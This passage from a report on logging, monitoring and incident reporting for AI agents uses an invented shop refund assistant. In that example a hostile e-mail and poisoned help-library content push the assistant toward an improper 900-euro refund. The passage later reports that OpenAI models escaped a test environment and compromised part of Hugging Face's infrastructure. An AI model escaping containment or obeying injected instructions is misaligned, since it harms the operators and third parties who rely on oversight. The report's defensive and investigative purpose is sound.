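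The table shows an invented trace of this task, with the question that staff could no longer answer if an entry were missing.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trace number and times | Trace 70315, six steps from 10:41:07 to 10:42:30 | Which records belong to this refund, and in what order did things happen? |
| User identity | Employee 17, logged in; customer's e-mail address, not verified | Who asked for this? |
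| Agent identity | Support assistant, using its own account | Did the assistant issue the refund, or did a person? |
| Model version | The exact version that answered | Did the problem begin when the provider changed the model? |
| Instruction version | System prompt 14 | Which refund policy did the model have? |
| Content sources | E-mail 9052, from outside; order 4821, from the shop's records; library passage 311, from staff | What had the model read, and who wrote it? |
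| Tool calls | Look up order 4821; refund 900 euros; refund 60 euros; send reply | What did the assistant try to do? |
| Permission decisions | 900 euros refused, above price paid; 60 euros allowed, approved by employee 17 | Did a control work, or did nobody check? |
| Results | 60 euros paid to the original card; reply sent to the customer | Did money or data leave, and where did it go? |

The software around the model should write these entries, because a hostile e-mail can influence anything the model writes.

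Recording content sources is especially useful after someone has poisoned the help library. Suppose the shop discovers a false refund policy in an imported forum post. If each trace lists the passages the assistant retrieved, staff can search the traces for that post and might find 38 refunds to check. Otherwise they would have to check every refund since the import, perhaps 1,400.

A shop that records only completed actions misses early warnings such as the refused request for 900 euros, which is the best sign in the trace that the e-mail might be hostile. Approvals also need their own entries. Without them, staff can't tell whether somebody approved a refund or the check never ran.

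When an agent uses a person's login, records can easily attribute its actions to that person. If the assistant used employee 17's account, the payment provider's records would show that the employee issued the refund. An investigator might then question the employee about a refund that an outsider's e-mail had caused.

Even a complete trace only lists the input the model had received before it generated the request for 900 euros, and doesn't establish why it did so. Staff could test the suspicious e-mail's effect by running the model again with and without it, several times each because the output varies. They would need the exact text and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

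### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for naming these fields in AI traces, so that a company with ten AI products doesn't need ten ways to search their records. A trace records each step as a "span" with a start, an end and named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows an agent task in which the span for the whole task contains a span for each model call and each tool call.

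OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation and the model. It has separate fields for the model the product requested and the model that generated the response, which helps when a provider uses one general name for a series of versions. The shop could record which version of its instructions was in use by changing the agent's version number whenever it edits the system prompt.

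By default, products that follow the conventions leave out prompts, replies and the values that the model passes to tools, because these can contain sensitive data. A default trace of the refund would show that the assistant called the refund tool at 10:42 and how long the call took, but not whether it had asked for 60 euros or 900, or what the e-mail said. The shop has to turn on content recording to capture the amount and the text of the e-mail.

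The agent conventions have no fields for some items in the sample trace, including the person the agent is working for and permission decisions, so the shop would have to add its own. Their data source field identifies a whole collection, such as the help library, but not the passage the assistant read.

The conventions are also unfinished. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found that they were still in "Development" status, with no public timetable for a stable version. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository had no official release by August 21. In October, Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, described the conventions as not yet stable.

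Changes to field names between versions affect anyone searching old records. For example, one version renamed the field for the model's provider, so a dashboard that looks for the old name will silently leave out every product that has switched to the new one. Fngi recommends translating field names into one consistent set before storing the data, and regularly checking that dashboards still cover everything they should.

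Support is growing despite this. *Inside the LLM Call* lists three coding assistants that can export telemetry in OpenTelemetry's format: GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Copilot produces full traces, Codex produces event logs and measurements, and Claude Code's traces were still in beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic also began a public beta of trace export for agents that other companies build on its platform.

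For other products, someone has to write the code that produces the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this requires finding suitable places in each framework to record from, matching its operations to the conventions, testing the result and repeating the work as the framework changes. The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing their plans and code. Until someone writes this code for a framework, the shop's traces will be missing the work that framework does.

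### Files that Copilot read without an audit entry

Records that a supplier promises may still be missing. When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a file, the customer's audit log should show that Copilot opened the file and for which employee. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that this entry was sometimes missing.

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that Korman discovered by accident that the log was unreliable, while testing a product that depended on it. An employee could also cause the omission on purpose, so someone about to leave for a competitor could have used Copilot to read company files without leaving the usual evidence. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

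Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft at once, and Copilot's behaviour had begun to change by July 10. Microsoft completed the repair on August 17 and rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". It did not assign a CVE number, and it told Korman on August 14 that it had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft said it had not given the flaw a CVE number because it assigns them when customers have to act to protect themselves, and this repair would reach customers automatically. When Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's published policy, the company replied that the flaw was not critical. Microsoft did assign a number to EchoLeak, the data-theft flaw in the same product, although it had repaired that flaw on its own servers too.

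Korman's case for telling customers is strong. The repair made later entries reliable but could not restore the missing ones. A company that had used the log to clear an employee of taking files, or to prove to a regulator who had opened medical records, had reason to recheck its conclusion, but could do so only if it knew about the gap. Korman's post gives one side of the dispute, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* relies on the same post. The post doesn't establish how many entries were missing or whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

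### Unrecorded changes in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is a separate Microsoft product with which companies build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that it failed to log four kinds of administrative change:

- sharing an agent with more users
- publishing a new version of an agent
- changing how an agent's users log in
- changing the settings for an agent's conversation log

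Microsoft's documentation listed all four as events logged by default. The researchers tested this by creating an agent, making the changes, waiting 24 hours and searching the log. The entries were missing from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025.

An intruder with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation logging. The company would have had no log entry for either change and no copy of what the agent told them. Datadog does not report that anyone did this.

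Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and repaired it by October 5. Datadog confirmed that month that all four events were appearing in the log. In November, the log was again missing changes to login and changes to conversation logging, the two events an intruder would most want to hide. Microsoft prepared another repair for January, after which one of the two appeared intermittently. On March 2, 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the remaining fault. When Datadog published its findings on March 10, it still could not get either event to appear reliably.

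The evidence is stronger for the original gap than for the relapse, because Microsoft confirmed only the original. Datadog also has a commercial interest, since it sells software that monitors these logs. But customers can easily repeat its test by making a harmless change to a test agent and checking whether the expected entry appears in the log. They should do this regularly, since entries that were present in October had disappeared by November.

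### What experts told NIST

These two cases involve one supplier. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took a wider view by collecting the opinions of people who monitor AI systems or study how to monitor them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, presents the results.

The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from US government agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. The report gives the total as more than 250, but these figures add up to 216. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by the kind of monitoring and the difficulty each one described.

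Several of the difficulties concern records:

- *Scattered logs.* Different parts of an AI system often run on different machines or at different companies, and each keeps its own log. Staff then struggle to assemble the steps of one task.
- *Missing standards.* Participants said that they lacked trusted guidelines and often did not know what to monitor. Measurements that differ from one use to the next also make it hard to build common tools.
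- *Cost.* Monitoring takes computing power and skilled people, and long agent tasks are especially expensive to follow. Some organisations may avoid it for this reason.
- *Limited visibility into suppliers.* A company that uses someone else's AI application often can't find out what the application does with its data. Developers, hosting companies and application builders each have only part of the information.
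- *Personal accounts.* Employees may use AI services through their own accounts or devices even when their employer provides an approved tool. The employer then has no record of what they uploaded.

The shop's mail server, help library, model provider and payment provider might each log the cracked-grinder refund under a different number. Unless the assistant passes one trace number to all of them, staff have to match the entries by time, which is unreliable when dozens of refunds go through in the same minute. If an employee pastes the complaint into a private chatbot account, that creates no entry in any of these logs.

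Rao and colleagues did not measure how common these problems are, so their findings are useful as a list of things to check, but not for estimating what share of AI products has scattered or missing logs. Participants described problems they knew about, and the center had selected many of the participants for their experience with monitoring. The workshops were not meant to represent all companies that use AI. The team took notes instead of recording the sessions, so its quotations are approximate.

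Surveys by companies that sell monitoring software need similar care, even when they report exact percentages. The people who answer are often customers or others with an interest in monitoring, and the seller benefits if gaps seem common.

### Complete records are also worth stealing

The most useful trace for an investigator contains the full text of everything the assistant read. Such traces also gather copies of customers' e-mails, addresses, orders and complaints in one place, often at an outside monitoring company. An intruder who couldn't get into the mailbox or the order database might find the same data in the traces. After the Drift theft, the intruder searched customers' support cases for passwords, which full traces may also contain.

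Sensitive data can get into telemetry even when nobody chose to record it. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry® Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that started a program with a password in the command. OpenTelemetry's recording software copied the whole command into the data it attached to every span, and the bank sent those spans to its monitoring supplier. Kröhling also reports finding login tokens in recorded web addresses and tax numbers in measurements. Kröhling's company sells tools that search for such data, and outsiders can't check the story because the company changed the details to protect the bank, but this kind of leak doesn't require an unusual mistake.

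#### Redaction

The product can remove or replace sensitive details in a trace before exporting it. If it replaces each customer's address with a fixed code, staff can still see that the same customer made five claims. A separate, well-protected table can link the codes to names for the few investigations that need the names.

Redaction works best on data with a regular form, such as card numbers, and is much less reliable on free text, where a customer might mention an illness while complaining about a grinder. Rao and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which programs that look for personal information mostly missed sensitive material in sexually explicit chats. They also cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's activity can help identify a user even without a name.

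Redaction can destroy evidence too. If the filter removes part of a hostile e-mail, staff may be unable to tell what misled the assistant. One compromise is to record the e-mail's number and fingerprint in the trace and leave the text in the mailbox, where the existing access limits still apply. The fingerprint would reveal a later change to the e-mail, but if someone deletes the e-mail, staff can't recover its text from the trace.

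#### Retention and access

The shop could keep full text for a short time and the rest of the trace for longer. Choosing the period is difficult because companies often discover break-ins late. The intruder in the Drift case was in Salesloft's GitHub account by March 2025 and began exporting customers' data in August. Thirty days of records would have covered the export but not the beginning of the break-in. Keeping everything for a year would have covered both, but a later intruder could then have stolen a year's worth of customer data.

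Keeping the text of suspicious conversations for longer reduces this conflict. The shop could delete a conversation's text after 30 days unless the refund tool refused a request or the customer disputed a payment. This helps only with attacks that lead to a refusal or a dispute. If a customer's polite lie about a cracked grinder led to neither, the shop would still delete the text after 30 days.

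Access to traces should be narrower than access to the product. A developer investigating slow replies needs times and model names, not customers' letters. Each time one of the few people with access to full text reads it, that should be logged, and nobody who can change the assistant should be able to edit its past records. Wang recommends deciding, before turning on content recording, which systems may record full text, where it may go, how long it stays there and who can retrieve it.

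If the shop uses a language model to summarise its traces, it should also treat them as untrusted content, since they may contain injections.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help decide who gets into a school. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people recognise dangerous situations, follow how the system performs after its sale and monitor its operation. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the provider and the organisation that uses the system must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

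The Act lists minimum log entries only for certain systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act states the purpose of the logs but does not specify which fields they must contain. It does not generally require a full copy of every prompt and reply.

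The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as some medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A company should therefore take its deadline from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

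A refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk, so these articles would not require the shop to log anything. They would if the shop used a similar agent to rank job applicants. In both cases, EU data-protection law limits what the shop may keep. The shop must have a purpose for the personal data in its traces, collect only what it needs for that purpose and delete the data when the purpose ends. Investigating fraud is a legitimate purpose, but the shop would find it hard to justify keeping every customer's e-mails indefinitely in case an investigation needed one of them.

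## How failures are noticed, handled and reported

The shop could keep a complete trace of every task and still miss a theft, because nobody reads 1,000 traces a day. Software has to pick out the few that a person should review.

### Four ways to search the records

The simplest way to notice failures is to set a rule for actions that should never happen. The shop's software could alert staff whenever the assistant requests a refund above the price paid or e-mails an address that isn't on the order. Such a rule works from the first occurrence and rarely raises a false alarm. But it covers only what somebody thought of in advance, so it would miss a customer who lies about a crack to get a 60-euro refund.

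Comparing activity with its normal pattern can catch problems that nobody listed in advance. Engineers call a gradual departure from that pattern drift. If the assistant normally issues 30 refunds a day, and refunds occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5. The shop might set an alarm at 47, about three standard deviations above the average. A thief who obtained 40 false refunds in one day would almost certainly trigger it, but one who took five a day would rarely do so. The count also rises for innocent reasons, such as customers returning gifts after Christmas. As with injection detectors, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare.

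A fixed set of test questions removes the variation customers introduce. The shop could write 200 complaints with known correct outcomes and run them every night with payments turned off. If the results get worse by more than chance would explain, something in the product has changed, perhaps the provider's model or the refund policy in the system prompt. The test won't detect a hostile e-mail in one customer's conversation, or a backdoor whose trigger isn't in any of the 200 complaints.

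An employee can also read a random sample of real replies. If a fault spoils 1% of replies and the employee reads 50 a day, the chance of seeing at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, on the first day and 97% within a week. If only one of a day's 1,000 replies leaks an address, the chance that it is in that day's sample is 5%. Random review is therefore better at finding recurring faults than single attacks. It also lets the shop estimate its overall failure rate, which it can't do from a count of alarms.

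### Why small changes are easy to miss

Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers 2% of the time, and a new model version raises this to 3%. The number of graded replies the shop needs from before the change, and again from after it, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With these rates,

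n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

An employee who grades 50 replies a day would need 76 days for the second group alone. By then, the extra percentage point would have amounted to about 760 spoiled replies.

Large changes are much easier to find. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes only about 135 replies in each group. The shop can also reduce the number by putting the same questions to both versions, since differences in difficulty between questions then cancel out. But it can't make up for a small sample by watching more measurements, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If it tests 20 every day at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm a day.

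A fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect in the overall failure rate. Suppose healthy servers give bad answers 2% of the time and faulty servers do so 10% of the time, but only 0.8% of requests go to the faulty servers. The overall failure rate rises from 2% to 2.064%, and detecting that increase would take about 760,000 graded replies in each sample being compared. Testing the faulty servers separately would take about 135 per sample.

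### Three faults that made Claude's answers worse

The failure rates in that example are invented, but the 0.8% comes from a real case. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The faults were in the systems that run Claude, and no attack caused them.

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 to September 4 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens |
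| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Some servers favoured tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer |
| Token selection | August 25 or 26 to September 12 | A bug in a compiler sometimes made servers discard the most probable next token |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. With the invented failure rates above, about 2,500 replies in each group would have been enough to detect the fault at that share. Some users were affected more than others because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

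Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

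Anthropic's tests had also missed the problem. The company normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers check some answers, and releases changes to a small group first. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests, and that these can miss isolated mistakes because Claude often recovers from them. A coding model that writes a wrong character and then corrects it can still pass a benchmark, even though the correction makes the user wait.

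The token-selection fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result depended on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the underlying bug until engineers removed the workaround the following August, believing they had fixed the cause. According to a notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), Anthropic had declared the fault resolved by September 9. Three days later, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) added that the fault had also affected Claude Opus 3.

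Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. The company said it would build better tools for investigating reported problems without weakening users' privacy.

Anthropic also developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Testing those systems matters most for the routing fault, because a correctly configured server would have passed a benchmark throughout August. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters before each release and switched to an exact method of selecting tokens, which is slightly less efficient. This is Anthropic's own account, including its statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand, but its admissions about its tests are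 fairly credible because they are against its interest.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table compares the Claude faults with six security incidents, using published dates.

| Incident | Who or what revealed it | From start to discovery | From discovery to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude quality faults | Users' complaints | About three weeks for the routing fault | Repairs between September 2 and 12 |
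| Flaw in Cline's issue-sorting job | Outside researcher | 11 days | 39 days |
| Malicious LiteLLM versions | Users whose machines crashed | 79 minutes | A little over an hour |
| Drift token theft | The supplier, Salesloft | 12 days from the first known export of customer data | Same day for the Salesforce tokens |
| Binance theft | Internal alert while money was leaving | Nine days from the attackers' entry into the AI tool | Transfers continued for nearly four hours |
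| EchoLeak | Outside researchers | Start not published | About four months |
| Copilot's missing audit entries | Outside researchers | Start not published | About a year from the first disclosure |

The companies' own monitoring seems to have raised the alarm in only two of the seven cases, the Drift and Binance thefts, and in both the thieves were already taking data or money. The Drift figure also makes the response look faster than it was, because the intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account since March, five months before anyone acted. The LiteLLM malware was discovered fastest, but only because of a lucky bug.

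Averaging these times wouldn't give a typical delay, because some start with a flaw that may never have harmed anyone and others with a theft in progress. The selection is also uneven, since researchers publish what they find, while a company that finds and fixes its own fault may say nothing, and failures that nobody noticed can't be included.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

If the shop learns that its assistant has e-mailed a customer's address to a stranger, it first has to stop the assistant. Staff need a switch in the ordinary software that blocks every tool request, because typing "stop" into the chat window relies on the model that somebody has just misled. They should also cancel any refunds waiting in a queue and stop any other agents the assistant has started.

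A thief who has copied an agent's credential can still use it after the agent is stopped. Staff have to revoke the credential, then test that every service rejects it. Cline's staff skipped this test and left a stolen token active. Binance had to build new revocation procedures while thieves were emptying its wallets. The shop could avoid that by practising revocation on a test credential and timing how long it takes to stop working everywhere.

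Before repairing anything, staff should copy the traces, saved memories and current settings, because restoring an earlier version may overwrite the evidence. They then have to decide which version to restore. If a false refund policy entered the help library on September 3 and an employee noticed it on September 20, a copy from September 19 would still contain it. Restoring the copy from September 2 would remove the false policy, but it would also lose 17 days of legitimate changes.

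Restoring only the library may also leave the false policy in the assistant's memory if the assistant saved a note based on it. If staff can't trace and delete that note, they may have to restore the memory to September 2 as well. Restoring an old software version can bring back flaws that later updates fixed. The safest course is to test the restored assistant with the test questions and several versions of the e-mail that caused the trouble, and to have an employee approve every refund for the first few days.

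Under EU data-protection law, the shop generally has 72 hours after learning of a leak of personal data to notify the authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the affected customers. The European Commission has proposed amending this law, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* noted in August 2026 that the changes were still under negotiation.

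A useful notice gives the dates of the incident, the data involved and any steps the recipient must take, such as revoking the keys that some customers had given Drift. A fault can require a notice even after it has been fixed, as the gap in Copilot's audit log did.

### Why public counts are unreliable

Many AI failures, such as a customer getting a refund by lying or a provider's answers getting worse, don't qualify for a CVE number. Suppliers also sometimes fix a flaw on their own servers without requesting a number. This also happens outside AI. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that many flaws in plugins for the website software WordPress never receive a CVE number.

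Counting CVE numbers can also exaggerate the danger. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* covers ten AI tools with 770 tracked CVEs in total and lists 33, or about 4%, with evidence that attackers had used them. Nine of the ten tools have exactly three such CVEs, which suggests that the list is a selection of examples rather than a complete count. Attackers may also have used some of the other CVEs without anyone noticing. Expel sells security monitoring, but a low count of flaws known to have been exploited doesn't obviously help its sales. Expel also found that vulnerability scanners covered between 22% and 100% of the exploited flaws it checked, depending on the tool.

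OWASP publishes round-ups of AI security incidents, but they don't give a usable rate either. OWASP describes its edition for the second quarter of 2026 as six selected cases. The third-quarter edition gives CVE numbers "where available", but OWASP's summaries of the three 2026 editions don't include a total for the cases that have one. The first edition covers January 1 to April 11 (OWASP, 2026) and the second starts on April 1, so adding them together could count a case from early April twice. The index by emmanuelgjr, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has more than 7,000 entries. The counts differ mostly because the compilers set out to collect different things.

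Even a large index contains only incidents that somebody made public. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits, lost customers and the risk of showing other attackers what works. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, so it is more likely to include a failure of a famous company's chatbot than one of a small shop's refund assistant. Several entries or articles may also repeat one original account.

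Better monitoring can make a company look less secure. Suppose one company has ten incidents, notices nine and publishes them all. Another has 100 but keeps poor records, notices two and publishes both. A public database would list more incidents for the first company, although the second had ten times as many. A rise in the database's total could likewise mean more attacks, more AI products, better detection or more willingness to report.

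### What companies must report in the European Union

Mandatory reporting rules could fill some of these gaps. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, Article 73 requires the provider to report a "serious incident" to the authority in the country where it happened. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

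- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident or probably did. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* summarises the deadlines, which run from when the provider learns of the incident. The general deadline is 15 days, reduced to 10 if someone has died and to 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

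These duties do not yet bind providers in practice. The postponement that the Commission proposed in November 2025 became law and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The amendment did not postpone Article 73 itself, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and under the amended Article 113 the rules that define those systems don't apply until the later dates. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed duties.

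The amendment also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The same applies to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, excludes some systems from this arrangement, including those in regulated products. It also gives the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring AI systems after their sale.

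Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable models) must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty was not postponed and has applied since August 2, 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that one way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, providers track relevant information, document and report incidents, and correct the causes throughout the model's life, including before release.

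Serious incidents can happen during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI told the public and the EU AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover future ones. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

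A loss of quality like Claude's could be a malfunction, but it would count as serious only if it led to one of the listed harms. The Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 lists significant drops in accuracy as examples of possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, so companies may disagree about borderline cases.

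Since September 11, 2026, another law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively using, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. Using a refund assistant doesn't by itself make the shop a manufacturer, and the assistant would not normally be high-risk. If a hostile e-mail got the assistant to pay a false refund and no personal data leaked, none of these laws would normally require the shop to report the incident.
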